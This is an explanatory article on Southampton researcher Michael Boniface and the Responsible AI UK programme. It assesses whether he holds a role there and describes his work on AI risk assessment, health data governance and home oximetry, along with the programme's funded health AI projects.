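# Michael Boniface and Responsible AI UK

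## Responsible AI UK and what its records show of Boniface's role

Michael Boniface is a Professorial Fellow of Information Technology at the University of Southampton in England, where he directs the IT Innovation Centre, which does applied research with outside partners. According to his biography from RUSI, a defence and security think tank, he currently works on data governance and artificial intelligence for health, including public health, chronic disease and integrated care.

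Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a research and funding programme led by the University of Southampton with money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. The university announced it in June 2023. Boniface's name does not appear in the programme's leadership team, in either of its annual reports or on Southampton's project page for it. He does work on closely related subjects at Southampton, and he has held senior posts in an earlier Southampton-led programme, the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), whose director now runs RAi UK.

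A second Michael Boniface, a technology executive, has chaired the Scottish Government's AI working group. Because both men are involved in AI, readers can easily mistake the executive's statements for the Southampton researcher's.

### What the terms mean

Responsible AI is AI that people design, deploy and govern to benefit others, while anticipating and reducing its harms. The term is broad enough to need explaining even to people who follow the subject. Tennison (2026), who chairs the advisory panel run by the Government Digital Service (GDS), asks what it means in a heading of *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* and places it alongside "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an issue of the University of Southampton's research magazine, RAi UK's chief executive, Gopal Ramchurn, describes responsible AI as requiring more than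 technical safety and accountability. He says that before people can trust a system, developers must also understand how it affects its users' wellbeing and rights, and the society around them.

Trustworthy AI is a narrower term for AI whose behaviour and safeguards give people good grounds to rely on it. Whether people actually trust it is a separate matter. They may trust a chatbot only because it sounds confident, and doctors may distrust a diagnostic tool that has passed every test. UKRI wanted the systems from the programme around the TAS Hub to be "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice".

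Data governance covers the rules and procedures that determine who may use data, for what purpose and under what safeguards. In a hospital, for instance, these rules determine whether a university team may analyse patient records and who is responsible if someone can identify a patient from the results.

### Origins and budget

In its call for applicants, UKRI asked for a leadership team to fund and coordinate other people's research. The team was to connect existing work on responsibility and trust across AI technologies, standards and regulation, digital society and business adoption. It was also to commission research and training and produce white papers.

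Southampton's consortium won the award, which the University of Southampton's *UK to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (14 June 2023) described as part of a £52 million announcement. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* gives a total £2 million higher, probably because UKRI counted £2 million of feasibility studies in businesses and the university did not. RAi UK was the largest item in both totals.

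Later documents put the budget at £35 million, which is consistent with the earlier figure. In May 2024 the University of Southampton (2024) described a four-year, £31 million programme and added that UKRI had committed another £4 million. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* gives the same figures. By the end of that year RAi UK was using the combined sum. Its annual report for 2023-24, *Vision to Reality* (2024), gives a £35 million investment, of which more than £17 million had gone into projects. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* calls it a five-year programme, whereas UKRI and Southampton give four years.

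The founding consortium had eight members across all four nations of the UK: Southampton, Nottingham, King's College London, Cambridge, UCL, Swansea, Queen's University Belfast and Glasgow. Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, has been chief executive from the start. His deputy is Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London, and Matt Jones of Swansea is chief operating officer.

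### Pillars and aims

RAi UK divides its work into pillars. The original plan, on the University of Southampton's *AI UK* project page, had four strands: ecosystem creation, research, skills, and public and policy engagement. Equality and inclusion was a principle across all four. RAi UK's *Our Pillars* now lists five pillars, because equities has become a separate one.

| Pillar | Chair | Main work |
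|---|---|---|
| Research and Innovation | Bashar Nuseibeh, Open University (since July 2025) | Funds research by teams from several disciplines |
| Skills | Muffy Calder, Glasgow | Supports training and teaching materials for schools, professions and the public |
| Equities | Elvira Perez Vallejos, Nottingham | Works on inclusion and on bias in systems and data |
| Public Engagement, Outreach and Policy | Sana Khareghani, King's College London | Advises government and regulators and involves the public |
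| Ecosystem Coordination | Gina Neff, Queen Mary | Builds partnerships with universities, business and government |

The programme uses "ecosystem" to mean the researchers, companies, public bodies and civil society groups that work on responsible AI, and the links between them. Its leaders thought those links were poor. *UKRI AI in Health & Social Care Symposium* (2024), a set of RAi UK slides from June 2024, describes the aim as "Cohering the Ecosystem" in "a Fragmented Landscape". Two maps in the slides, one with RAi UK and one without, each show more than a dozen other bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute, the standards body BSI, government, industry and the TAS Hub. RAi UK offered these organisations research-based advice, project funding, and working groups and events to bring them together.

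The programme has engaged with 236 companies, 108 universities, 37 non-governmental organisations and 35 government agencies, according to its second annual report (RAi UK, 2025). In September 2025, it held the first UK AI Research Symposium with two UKRI research hubs. The event, at Northumbria University, drew 340 researchers from 59 institutions. By November 2025, the programme was calling itself the national convenor of the UK's academic AI ecosystem (RAi UK, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The totals measure contact, and a company that sent someone to one workshop may count the same as a long-term partner, so they are weak evidence that the landscape has become less fragmented.

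The programme's aims have also shifted somewhat towards AI adoption. Ramchurn wrote in the 2025 report that it had reassessed its strategy to have more impact now while anticipating future threats. Its plans for 2026 include helping to turn research into business, helping the National Health Service (NHS) adopt AI, working with police and defence bodies, widening AI skills and finding better ways to measure how AI systems perform.

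### The evidence on Boniface

A leading role in RAi UK would be easy to see in its published records. UKRI warned applicants that the leadership team would need more time than a standard research grant takes, and it expected principal investigators to join wider discussions with government. People who do this work are named on team pages, in reports and on event programmes, and RAi UK has published plenty of all three.

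Boniface does not appear on either of two nearly identical lists of RAi UK's leaders, dated almost two years apart. The symposium slides of June 2024 show a team of sixteen, including Ramchurn, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the robotics researcher Shoaib Ehsan from Southampton. The leadership page had seventeen people in May 2026. Derek McAuley had gone by then, while Nuseibeh and the chief of staff, Aled Lloyd Owen, had arrived. Boniface could have joined and left between those dates, but the 2025 annual report, which includes a welcome to Nuseibeh, does not mention Boniface.

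The committee pages are more informative in one respect, because they include people below the rank of senior professor. RAi UK's research committee has eleven members, including a representative of early-career researchers at Nottingham and the programme's head of projects. The equities side has eight, including a postdoctoral researcher and a training coordinator. The skills committee has four, and a further list, apparently for public engagement and policy, has seven. Boniface is on none of these. The named office-holders for ecosystem coordination are Neff, described as chair in RAi UK's *Professor Gina Neff*, and her deputy, Jack Stilgoe of UCL. The group may well have other members, so Boniface could still belong to it.

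Given his subject, Boniface would most likely appear in the Health and Social Care Working Group. One version of RAi UK's page for the group lists twelve team members and four expert panellists, drawn from surgery, engineering, Parliament and a medical device company, but he is not among them. The version online in August 2026 is less conclusive. It lists three leaders and five people from the main leadership team, then describes in general terms a wider network of clinicians, academics and industry partners. Boniface could belong to that network without being named. If he did, he would be one of many members who contribute independent expertise, rather than someone running part of the programme.

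Boniface was also not on the speaking programme of the June 2024 symposium, although Ganesh Vigneswaran, a clinical lecturer from his university, spoke there about AI in medical team meetings. RAi UK's public participation working group, a smaller body under Stilgoe, has six members, including Tennison but not Boniface.

The two annual reports also cover people who hold no office. The 2023-24 report introduces the leaders and researchers and ends with an index of projects, but it doesn't list Boniface among the leaders or in any project team. The 2025 report credits project leads, prize winners, enterprise fellows and people who wrote responses to government consultations, and he is not among them. However, its case studies mostly credit only the person in charge, and RAi UK says it supports more than 150 researchers. The 2025 report is therefore good evidence that Boniface was not leading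 a featured project, but much weaker evidence that he did no work on anyone else's project.

Southampton's project page for RAi UK, as it stood in July 2026, lists Ramchurn as lead researcher and Hall and Ehsan as the other researchers. The publications on that page, dated 2024 to 2026, have dozens of authors. Boniface does not appear in either list.

His detailed personal profile at the University of Southampton lists his TAS Hub posts, a role in the Southampton Biomedical Research Centre and European projects going back more than a decade, but not RAi UK. A £31 million programme at his own university would be odd to leave out. However, the profile is undated and academics often don't keep such pages up to date, so the omission deserves less weight than the project page.

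None of these documents gives Boniface a title in RAi UK. The remaining argument for his involvement is his close association with Ramchurn and Hall. Ramchurn directs the TAS Hub, where Boniface has been deputy director, and Hall directs Southampton's Web Science Institute, where Boniface is an associate director.

These ties make it likely that Boniface knows the people who run RAi UK, but they do not make him part of it, because the TAS Hub and RAi UK are separate awards. UKRI gave Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London £12 million for the TAS Hub in September 2020. RAi UK came almost three years later, with a larger consortium and its own leadership. A post in the TAS Hub does not carry over to RAi UK, so a person has to be named in the new grant or appointed afterwards. RAi UK's own maps of the field show the TAS Hub as a separate body. Ramchurn holds posts in both, and his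 entry on the RAi UK leadership page lists both titles.

Sharing an employer is even weaker evidence of a role in RAi UK. Ramchurn says Southampton has one of the largest AI research groups in the UK, but only three Southampton staff are on the RAi UK project page.

Boniface could still be a co-investigator on the award without appearing in any of these places. A co-investigator is a researcher named on a grant who shares responsibility for the work with the principal investigator. He is unlikely to be one, because Southampton's project page would normally list a co-investigator at the university alongside Hall and Ehsan. But that page is a public summary, and the authoritative list of investigators is in UKRI's grant record. *Ethical aspects of artificial intelligence*, a paper for urologists that RAi UK helped to fund, gives the grant number as EP/Y009800/1.

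## Boniface's work on trustworthy AI and health data before 2023

### The TAS Hub

The clearest link between Boniface and the people who now run RAi UK is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub. Autonomous systems are machines and software that act with little human direction, such as driverless cars. According to the University of Nottingham's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS)* page, the reasoning behind the hub is that these systems must satisfy users and the public as well as pass formal checks, because public opinion can badly damage an industry, as with genetically modified crops and fracking. The hub coordinated six research teams in a £33 million programme, according to *AI regulation*, its 2023 response to a government consultation.

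Boniface was both deputy director and impact director of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub. His University of Southampton profile lists both posts without dates, but the brochure for the hub's 2024 showcase still lists him as impact director (TAS Hub, 2024), so he held that post after RAi UK had started. In the brochure, he credits the programme with showing that trustworthy autonomous systems can help individuals and the economy, and can "create a more inclusive society". His examples include acceptance of autonomy in healthcare and creative projects for people with disabilities. The brochure is promotional, so the quotation is better evidence of what he wanted from the programme than of what it achieved.

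Ramchurn and all three of the hub's universities went on to RAi UK, but the hub's methods are harder to trace there. The hub developed prompts and cards that take designers through ethical questions, and recommended them in its consultation response as an alternative to tick-box compliance. The response has fourteen authors, including Ramchurn but not Boniface.

RAi UK raised the same worry about box-ticking in its November 2025 white paper, which draws lessons from the TAS programme. It recommended involving users from the start of development and asked how to "create a sustained, international equivalent" of the hub. It also called for automated tools, because people cannot evaluate the growing number of AI systems by hand. Boniface's centre at Southampton had been building such a tool, but the white paper's review of lessons does not mention it.

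### Assessing the risks of an AI system

Spyderisk is a free, open-source tool for finding and rating risks. Phillips, Taylor and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Automated Knowledge-Based Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Boniface is the third of five authors, all from the IT Innovation Centre, and the TAS Hub paid for part of the work. The paper is about cybersecurity, but the centre has used the same method for AI.

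Spyderisk follows ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information security risks. Analysts who follow the standard are meant to identify threats, but it includes little guidance on how. Many use spreadsheets and their own judgement, which works poorly when a fault in one part of a system can spread to others.

An analyst using Spyderisk first draws the system as it should work. The drawing shows assets, such as computers, data, programs, people and places, and the relations between them. For instance, a laptop hosts a program, and a nurse uses it. Each asset has trustworthiness attributes, which describe the good behaviour people expect from it. Data should be accurate and confidential, and staff should be able to spot a deceptive email. Most attributes have a matching consequence, such as loss of confidentiality.

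Experts have already written a library of 595 general threats, so the analyst does not have to list them. Each threat has a pattern of assets and relations in which it can occur. The software fills in details the analyst left out, such as network routes and stored copies of data, and then searches the drawing for every pattern. Some threats are accidents or deliberate attacks, which become more likely when an asset is less trustworthy. Others are unavoidable knock-on effects. The consequence of one threat can cause another, so threats can form chains.

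Spyderisk rates likelihood in words, on a six-point scale from negligible to very high, with roughly a tenfold difference between neighbouring points. "Medium" means about once a year, and "low" means possible but not inevitable during the system's lifetime. The team had earlier used a Bayesian network, which works with numerical probabilities, but dropped it because it needed too many of them. The calculation now runs as follows:

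1. The software sets every threat to the lowest likelihood and every asset to its default trustworthiness, unless the analyst has chosen a lower level.
2. It raises the likelihood of each threat according to its causes. If a threat needs several conditions at once, the least likely condition sets the limit.
3. Controls, such as staff training or a firewall, put a ceiling on the likelihood of the threats they address.
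4. Each consequence takes the likelihood of the most likely threat that can cause it. It may then make an asset less trustworthy, which makes further threats more likely.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until nothing changes. This has to happen eventually, because likelihoods can only rise and trustworthiness can only fall, on scales with a fixed number of points.
6. A look-up table combines the likelihood of each consequence with its impact to give a risk level. The analyst only has to set the impact for the most important assets.

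The table ranks rare, severe events above frequent, minor ones. The team chose this ranking partly because they suspected, based on what they say is anecdotal evidence, that organisations overestimate how well they would handle a rare event.

Controls can also create new threats. Passwords, for example, keep some intruders out but can be stolen. Spyderisk therefore adds the threats a control creates as well as reducing those it addresses.

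Phillips and colleagues tested the method on a 2014 attack on a German steel mill, in which attackers used a deceptive email to enter the office network and then reached the furnace controls. The team drew 13 assets and 19 relations, and the software found 871 threats in less than a minute. The most likely route to the furnace, which had medium likelihood and high risk, matched the published account. Adding a firewall between the office and plant networks reduced the likelihood to low and the risk to medium. The most likely attack then went through the router, so the team added protection there too.

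This is a useful demonstration but a fairly weak test. The researchers already knew the route when they drew the mill, and they had to fill gaps in the published account with their own assumptions. A stronger test would have someone draw a system without knowing how it had failed.

### Extending the method to AI

Boniface led the TAS Hub project that set out to apply this method to AI, according to the University of Southampton's *Foundations of a Trustworthiness Risk Assessment Framework for AI Systems (F-TRAIDS)*. The five-month project aimed to add AI assets and qualities such as explainability, transparency and data quality to the model, according to the IT Innovation Centre's *F-TRAIDS* page. The page names both the European Commission and the TAS Hub as funders, but the hub is more likely because it listed F-TRAIDS among its own projects for 2022-23.

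Five months was only enough to start this work, and in 2024 the Spyderisk team was still developing its models of threats to and from AI, especially in healthcare. The following year, Boniface's colleagues Senior and Taylor published a fuller account, *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*. The paper describes how an error in training data makes the training process unreliable, which gives the model the wrong internal settings and leads it to make inaccurate predictions. Checking the model before use can prevent this.

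An invented example, which is not from any of these papers, shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients with diabetes are at risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

- **Assets:** The analyst draws the patient records, the training program, the model, its predictions and the nurse who reads them.
- **Impact:** A missed warning could seriously harm a patient, so the analyst rates the impact of inaccurate predictions as high.
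- **Likelihood:** Some clinics record blood sugar in different units, so the analyst gives the records only medium trustworthiness. The software follows the error from the records to the predictions and rates inaccurate predictions as medium likelihood.
- **Risk:** Medium likelihood and high impact give a high risk, as in the steel mill.
- **Control:** The hospital tests the model on records that staff have checked by hand. If this caps the likelihood at low, the risk falls to medium.
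- **Side effect:** The checked records are another copy of patients' data, which someone could leak, so the analyst has to look at that risk as well.

The result depends heavily on the analyst's initial settings. If the analyst had trusted the records completely, this chain would have looked much less likely, and the hospital might have skipped the check. The impact scale also suits medicine poorly, because it measures damage to an organisation's business. A hospital would have to decide, without help from the software, how harm to a patient compares with a serious loss of business function.

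### Designing AI with notebooks

Patients and clinicians may also notice problems that a technical model leaves out. Boniface worked on a way to involve them using computational notebooks, documents that combine text and charts with computer code that readers can run and change. A patient can change an input and see what happens to the prediction.

For *Computational notebooks as co-design tools* (2023), Ayobi, Hughes and nine colleagues, including Boniface, worked with young adults with diabetes, family carers and clinicians. In design workshops, participants used a notebook containing an example model that predicted health risks in diabetes care. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

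Participants particularly valued the interactive charts, which helped people with different backgrounds learn together and think about how the model might help or harm patients. Participants also made fictional feature importance plots. Such a plot normally ranks the inputs that most affect a model's predictions. By inventing their own, participants could show developers which care needs mattered to them, including any the example model ignored.

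Some participants had trouble running the code. Members of the groups also differed in knowledge and power, and a notebook does not remove these differences. A young patient, for instance, may hesitate to contradict a doctor even when both can see the same chart. The findings cover what participants valued and found difficult, so they support using notebooks for early discussion but do not show that the method produces safer or more accurate models. All the participants had a connection to diabetes care, so it is unclear how well notebooks would work with the wider public.

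### The Social Data Foundation

Models like these need health data, and Boniface was working on access to it before the TAS Hub existed. In 2019 he helped lead the Coalition for Innovation and Digital Health Research, which brought the University of Southampton together with the local NHS, three hospital trusts and a regional health science network. According to his university profile, the coalition laid the groundwork for the Social Data Foundation, a proposed organisation for sharing health and social care data.

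A 2020 white paper with Boniface as first author described the aim as "removing barriers and accelerating existing processes" while keeping high standards of governance and security. The University of Southampton's *New data sharing initiative in Southampton to improve public health* (2021) reported that the university, Southampton City Council and the city's hospital trust agreed in May 2021 to create the foundation.

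*The Social Data Foundation model* (Boniface, Carmichael and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account. Boniface is the first of six authors and helped develop the concept and method and write the first draft, but the claims are joint. The paper starts from the point that education, work and early childhood all affect health. To study these effects, researchers have to link medical records with other data, which different organisations hold and release through slow, manual approval processes.

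Usually, an organisation that approves a request for data sends the researchers a copy. The organisation then has little control over how they use it or what they combine it with. Combining datasets can make it easier to identify someone, even if neither dataset contains names. Organisations may therefore release only summary figures, or nothing at all.

The foundation would instead be a trusted research environment, a secure system where approved researchers can analyse data without taking them away. Several groups would share the decisions about access:

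| Who | Role in decisions |
|---|---|
| Foundation board | Sets the rules and approves projects; its members represent data providers, data users and citizens |
| Citizen representatives | Sit on the board and run public involvement |
| Independent guardian | A team of data governance experts outside the board, who assess proposed uses and audit daily activity |
| Data protection officer | Advises on data protection law and the risk of identifying people |
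| Data providers | Set the licence terms for their own data |

Researchers would still need the usual ethics approvals. The board could not override a provider's licence, so a hospital that joined would keep its say over its own records.

The safeguards follow the "Five Safes", a framework first devised for the Office for National Statistics. It covers the people who use the data, their projects, the setting, the data themselves and the outputs. The safeguards also include a sixth, "safe return", for cases where results go back to the clinic that supplied the data and could identify a patient there. This requires permission and the patient's consent.

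Each project would have its own isolated space, and analysts could not download the datasets. In one version, the data would stay with the organisations that held them. The system would check the risk of identifying someone when each organisation received a query, when it processed the query, after the results were linked, and after the final analysis. If the risk was too high, the system would withhold the data. The risk ratings would come from the Southampton modelling approach behind Spyderisk.

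A shared log that nobody could alter would record what analysts did. Small programs would enforce the licence terms automatically, so if a hospital prohibited linking its records, the linking program could not use them. Much of this was still a design in 2022, and the authors said they had yet to work out the specific functions and licence terms.

They claimed five benefits: more power for citizens, greater assurance for the organisations involved, faster approvals, easier discovery of data and results, and local solutions that could spread nationally. To test these claims, they imagined running a larger version of MELD through the foundation. MELD, a Southampton project on why some people develop several long-term conditions before the age of 50, had two datasets: a study of more than 17,000 people born in one week in 1970 and the health records of 700,000 patients in Hampshire and the Isle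 of Wight.

They called this a "thought-exercise", and it did not measure whether approvals became faster or patients had more influence. They also acknowledged that one person helped lead both MELD and the foundation, so each might have shaped the other. They argued that the overlap showed the design came from experience as well as reading, which is a fair defence of the design but doesn't make the test independent.

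The Open Data Institute's *The Social Data Foundation* describes the foundation as an early-stage partnership and praises Boniface's "determination and dedication". The institute produced this case study with Microsoft, a partner in the foundation, so it is not a disinterested assessment. Its main practical example is a tool to predict which hospital patients will need care after they leave, but the team was still developing the algorithms. The institute says the foundation will have succeeded if it benefits patients, providers and communities.

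The main objection to data institutions of this kind is that good rules may not earn public trust if people dislike how organisations use their data. Centre for Care's *Who cares about data?* (2023) makes this criticism of government policy, citing the health department's decision to award a large contract to the technology company Palantir. The criticism also applies to the Southampton foundation, although the paper is not about it. Patients might accept research at their local hospital but object to a company that later gains access.

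Boniface and colleagues had addressed the general problem a year earlier. They accepted that obeying the law is not enough and that a data institution also needs a "social license", meaning continuing public approval of what it does. They proposed giving citizens a place on the board, involving them in designing projects and publishing evidence of benefits and risks. The proposal is reasonable, but the citizen representatives would be experts in patients' views, who may not be typical patients. It would also work only if the board was willing to reject projects the public opposed, including ones its own members wanted.

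### Home oxygen readings during COVID-19

Boniface's work on monitoring COVID-19 patients at home reached the NHS more directly. According to his University of Southampton profile, he worked with NHS partners across North Hampshire to test whether pulse oximeter readings taken at home could show that patients with suspected COVID-19 were getting worse. A pulse oximeter is a small device, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates the oxygen level in the blood. The profile says this work supported COVID virtual wards, in which hospital staff monitor patients at home, and informed national policy.

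According to the profile, Boniface also started RECOxCARE, a programme in South East England, which Dr Matt Inada-Kim then expanded into COVID Oximetry @home, a £60 million national programme. The World Health Organization adopted the clinical model.

This is the university's own account, and it does not give the study's design, number of patients or results. It supports a link between Boniface's research and national home monitoring, but it does not show how accurately the readings predicted which patients would deteriorate or how much the study influenced the decision to expand.

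## The health and data projects that Responsible AI UK has funded since 2023

Boniface's earlier work dealt with identifying an AI system's risks, involving patients in design and giving researchers safe access to health data. RAi UK's health projects address several of the same problems, but other people lead them, and Boniface is not on any of the project teams listed in 2024.

### Funding streams and awards

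In its first year RAi UK received more than 370 applications for research money. It funded 23 projects, about one application in sixteen, and awarded £14.6 million, according to RAi UK's 2023-24 report. The money went out through four streams:

- Three keystone projects, the largest awards, study new problems with generative and other AI.
- Eleven international partnerships link British teams with research organisations abroad.
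- Seven impact accelerators help existing research reach users faster.
- Two satellite projects, which UKRI paid for with extra money, look at productivity and at the public's say in AI.

RAi UK has since added cornerstone projects led by its own postdoctoral researchers, and enterprise fellowships for academics who want to turn their research into a business.

RAi UK lists four of the 23 projects under health and wellbeing. This understates the health work, because two of the three keystone projects, AdSoLve and PHAWM, also have medical cases. The third keystone project is about policing and the courts.

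| Project | Leader | Funding stream | Main health question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdSoLve | Maria Liakata, Queen Mary | Keystone | Are language models fit for medical use? |
| PHAWM | Simone Stumpf, Glasgow | Keystone | Can patients and staff audit AI themselves? |
| DOMINOS | Radu Calinescu, York | International partnership | Can software check AI against social and ethical norms? |
| RAI4MH | Rafael Mestre, Southampton | International partnership | Are language tools for mental health biased? |
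| The Human Role to Guarantee an Ethical AI in Healthcare | Raquel Iniesta, King's College London | International partnership | Who is accountable when doctors and AI decide together? |
| AEGIS | Andrew McStay, Bangor | Impact accelerator | What standards should apply to AI that imitates empathy? |
| BrainHealthX | Zoe Kourtzi, Cambridge | Enterprise fellowship | Can AI predict dementia early? |

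RAi UK's figures for the whole portfolio mostly measure activity, not whether any patient received better care. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 157 publications, 103 collaborations and 36 influences on policy under the description "significant real-world impact". These figures come from Researchfish, a system in which researchers record their own results. The amount of further funding is unclear, because the report gives it as £1.9 million in one place and at least £3 million in another.

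### AdSoLve: testing language models for medicine

Liakata's project studies large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in medicine and law. It runs until March 2028. The plan on RAi UK's *AdSoLve* page responds to a weakness in existing tests. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did very well on questions from the US medical licensing exam, but picking an answer from a list is very different from diagnosing a patient or following one over several months.

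AdSoLve's alternative works roughly as follows:

1. The team reviews laws, official guidance and ethical principles, and turns them into criteria such as privacy, factual accuracy and inclusivity.
2. In workshops, clinicians and other specialists work out what a particular task requires. In March 2025 they discussed summaries of therapy sessions and chatbots that help people manage their own mental health.
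3. The team divides each task into smaller ones and chooses a measure for each. It reuses existing tests where they fit and writes new ones where they don't, for instance for privacy.
4. Where models do badly, the team looks for ways to correct them, such as further training on the order of events.

The order of events matters in medicine. Suppose a patient stopped taking a drug and then began to have panic attacks. A summary that reversed the two events could report both correctly and still hide a possible cause. A test that checked facts one at a time would miss the mistake, so the benchmark needs a separate measure of timing. According to the plan, LLMs did worse at tasks involving the order of events than people and even some small specialised models. That finding applied to the models of 2024, and it needs testing again because current ones are far more capable.

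The clearest recent finding comes from *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025). The online bibliography *Maria Liakata* lists the paper under a slightly different title. It is unclear whether AdSoLve paid for the work. The researchers compared two ways of using a model to answer questions from a patient's long medical history. In one, the model received all the notes. In the other, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search step first picked out the relevant passages and the model received only those.

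The researchers tested models of different sizes on multiple-choice questions, questions whose answers were in the text, and questions that needed a written answer. Retrieval did better on all three, so a hospital should not assume that a model works best when it has the whole record. One risk of retrieval is that the model cannot use a passage that the search step missed.

RAi UK also says that three NHS trusts piloted AdSoLve's toolkit, that "identified demographic bias" in their diagnostic tools fell by 15%, and that clinicians' confidence in AI output rose by 20%. If accurate, these would be the most important health results in the programme. However, RAi UK does not name the trusts or the tools, or say how many clinicians took part or how bias was measured. The 15% could mean that a ten-point gap between two groups' error rates shrank to 8.5 points, or that staff found 15% fewer biased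 cases. RAi UK's account of AdSoLve's work streams and events does not mention the pilots.

The rise in confidence would be hard to interpret even if the full method were known. It is good news if the tools became more accurate or clinicians learned when to rely on them. But if the tools still made as many mistakes, more confident clinicians might catch fewer of them.

AdSoLve's 2026 papers cover answering questions from electronic health records, diagnosing diseases of the arteries and veins in the legs, and tracking changes in people's mental health through their social media posts.

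### PHAWM: audits by people without AI training

AdSoLve involves clinicians in designing tests. PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) aims to let people with no AI background carry out the tests themselves. Stumpf leads the project's 31 researchers at seven universities. They are building a set of software tools, called a workbench, for auditing an AI system, and a method that sets out who should do an audit, when and how.

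One of their two health cases is Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA), a system that estimates how likely a person is to go into hospital as an emergency within the next year, so that health staff can help earlier. NHS National Services Scotland and Public Health Scotland developed it, and it produces new scores every month for about 80% of people in Scotland. AI experts have found bias in SPARRA, according to RAi UK's *PHAWM* page. The project aims to have health professionals, NHS managers and patients examine it too.

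The team held three-hour health workshops with 17 participants. They discussed what people would need to know about a system and how to define and measure harm, and they commented on early designs for the workbench. Applied to SPARRA, an audit along these lines might go like this:

1. A patient reads what the system predicts, which records it uses and what staff do with the score.
2. She worries that people who rarely see a doctor will get low scores even when they are seriously ill, because their records contain so little.
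3. The auditors choose a measure. Among people who later needed emergency care, they compare how often SPARRA had given a low score to those with few earlier appointments and to those with many.
4. If the system missed far more people in the first group, the auditors report the problem and ask the NHS to correct the model or warn staff about it.

The patient can raise the concern without knowing how the model works, but she needs someone to give her the right figures. That is difficult with SPARRA because its detailed data are not public.

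The workshops also changed the project's vocabulary. Participants preferred "event" to "harm" because they thought an audit should record good outcomes as well as bad ones. The 96 museum, library and other heritage professionals in a separate set of workshops also preferred "event".

The workshops involved only 17 people across both health cases, SPARRA and a system that analyses videos of children to help identify those with an insecure attachment to their carers. RAi UK describes the participants as patients, teachers and parents, so only some of them were there to represent SPARRA's users, and it mentions no health professionals or NHS managers. The workshops were useful for designing the tool, but they did not test whether ordinary people can find harms that experts miss.

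SPARRA would suit such a test well. Researchers could give lay auditors the system without telling them what the experts found, then see whether they noticed the same bias and found anything new. The team released the first version of the workbench, with open code, by October 2025. *All Eyes on the Ranker*, a 2026 paper from the project, covers participatory auditing of search results rather than the health cases.

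### DOMINOS: turning norms into rules

DOMINOS, a partnership between York and the University of Toronto, tries to find a system's problems earlier than an audit usually would, by writing down how the system should behave and checking its design. The team works with social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms.

Norms such as "keep patients safe" and "respect their choices" are too vague for software to check. Someone first has to turn them into rules with a trigger, an action and any exceptions. A made-up rule for a robot that helps people at home could be:

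> When the robot detects that the patient has fallen, it must alert a carer within two minutes, unless the patient says they do not need help.

The DOMINOS toolkit supports three stages of work on such rules. The first is specification, which means writing the rule in a formal language so that it has one exact meaning. For example, "detects a fall" has to match a signal from the robot's sensors.

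Validation then checks that the rules work together. Suppose another rule stops the robot from sending any messages for an hour after the patient asks for privacy. If the patient falls ten minutes after asking, the robot cannot obey both rules. Software can search for sequences of events like this one and show them to the people who wrote the rules, who must then decide whether safety or privacy comes first.

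The last stage, verification, checks the system's design against the rules. The project considers disruption at this stage because changes in the surroundings, user mistakes and deliberate attacks can all make a well-designed system break its rules. A lost internet connection could stop the robot from alerting anyone, so its designers might add a loud alarm or a mobile phone link.

As with Spyderisk, the result depends on what people put in. A patient with a head injury may be confused and insist nothing is wrong, and the rule above would then let the robot do nothing. A nurse would probably notice this gap sooner than a programmer. The project therefore collected examples of AI systems and the norms they should follow, including a diagnostic system called DAISY and a home assistance system called ALMI, and tried its method with technical and non-technical users.

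A paper from the project won a distinguished paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering, which is good evidence that other researchers valued the method. The evidence of medical benefit is much weaker. The team is applying its work to a robotic system for breast screening, which RAi UK presents as an example of "tangible patient benefit" without giving any results from patients.

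### RAI4MH: bias in language tools for mental health

RAI4MH is the health project with the closest ties to Boniface's university, Southampton. Mestre and Stuart Middleton, both at Southampton, work with the Institute for Experiential AI at Northeastern University in the US. They study natural language processing, software that analyses or produces human language, including systems that combine text with other kinds of data. Developers have proposed using such tools to detect online abuse and signs that someone is considering suicide.

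According to RAi UK, the project set out to examine existing models and datasets for bias, assess their ethical effects, and design a new evaluation framework with mental health practitioners and others. Both models and datasets can be sources of bias. A dataset may contain few posts from a particular group, or its labellers may have misunderstood that group's slang, in which case a model trained on those labels will learn the same mistakes.

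An overall score is not enough because it can hide differences between groups. Suppose a tool for finding posts by people at risk of suicide is tested on 1,000 such posts, 900 by native English speakers and 100 by people who learned English later. If it finds 90% of the first group's posts and 70% of the second's, it finds 88% overall but is three times as likely to miss a post from the smaller group. Evaluators also have to look at false alarms, because wrongly flagging someone as suicidal may lead to an unwanted and distressing intervention.

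RAi UK's annual reports include these aims but no measured rates of bias from the project. Its publication lists link RAI4MH to a 2024 workshop report, a 2025 paper on protecting language models against deliberately misleading inputs, and two briefings on AI and mental healthcare that Parliament's science and technology office published in 2025. The briefings suggest that the team's subject reached policymakers, but they do not show that any tool became fairer.

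### Smaller health projects

Iniesta's project at King's College London, with the Open University of Catalonia and the Catalan government, examines decisions that doctors and AI make together. The team planned panel discussions with clinicians, patients, companies and officials on who is accountable for such decisions and how to avoid dehumanising care. It would use the results to refine its earlier model of what people can do to keep medical AI ethical. RAi UK's annual reports contain no findings from the panels.

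McStay's AEGIS team works on technical standards for AI that interprets or imitates human emotions. The engineering body IEEE published one, P7014, in 2024, and a second, on AI companions and assistants, was due in 2026. RAi UK credits AEGIS with completing the first standard, but its previous annual report described P7014 as separate work that AEGIS was building on, so it is hard to tell how much the project contributed.

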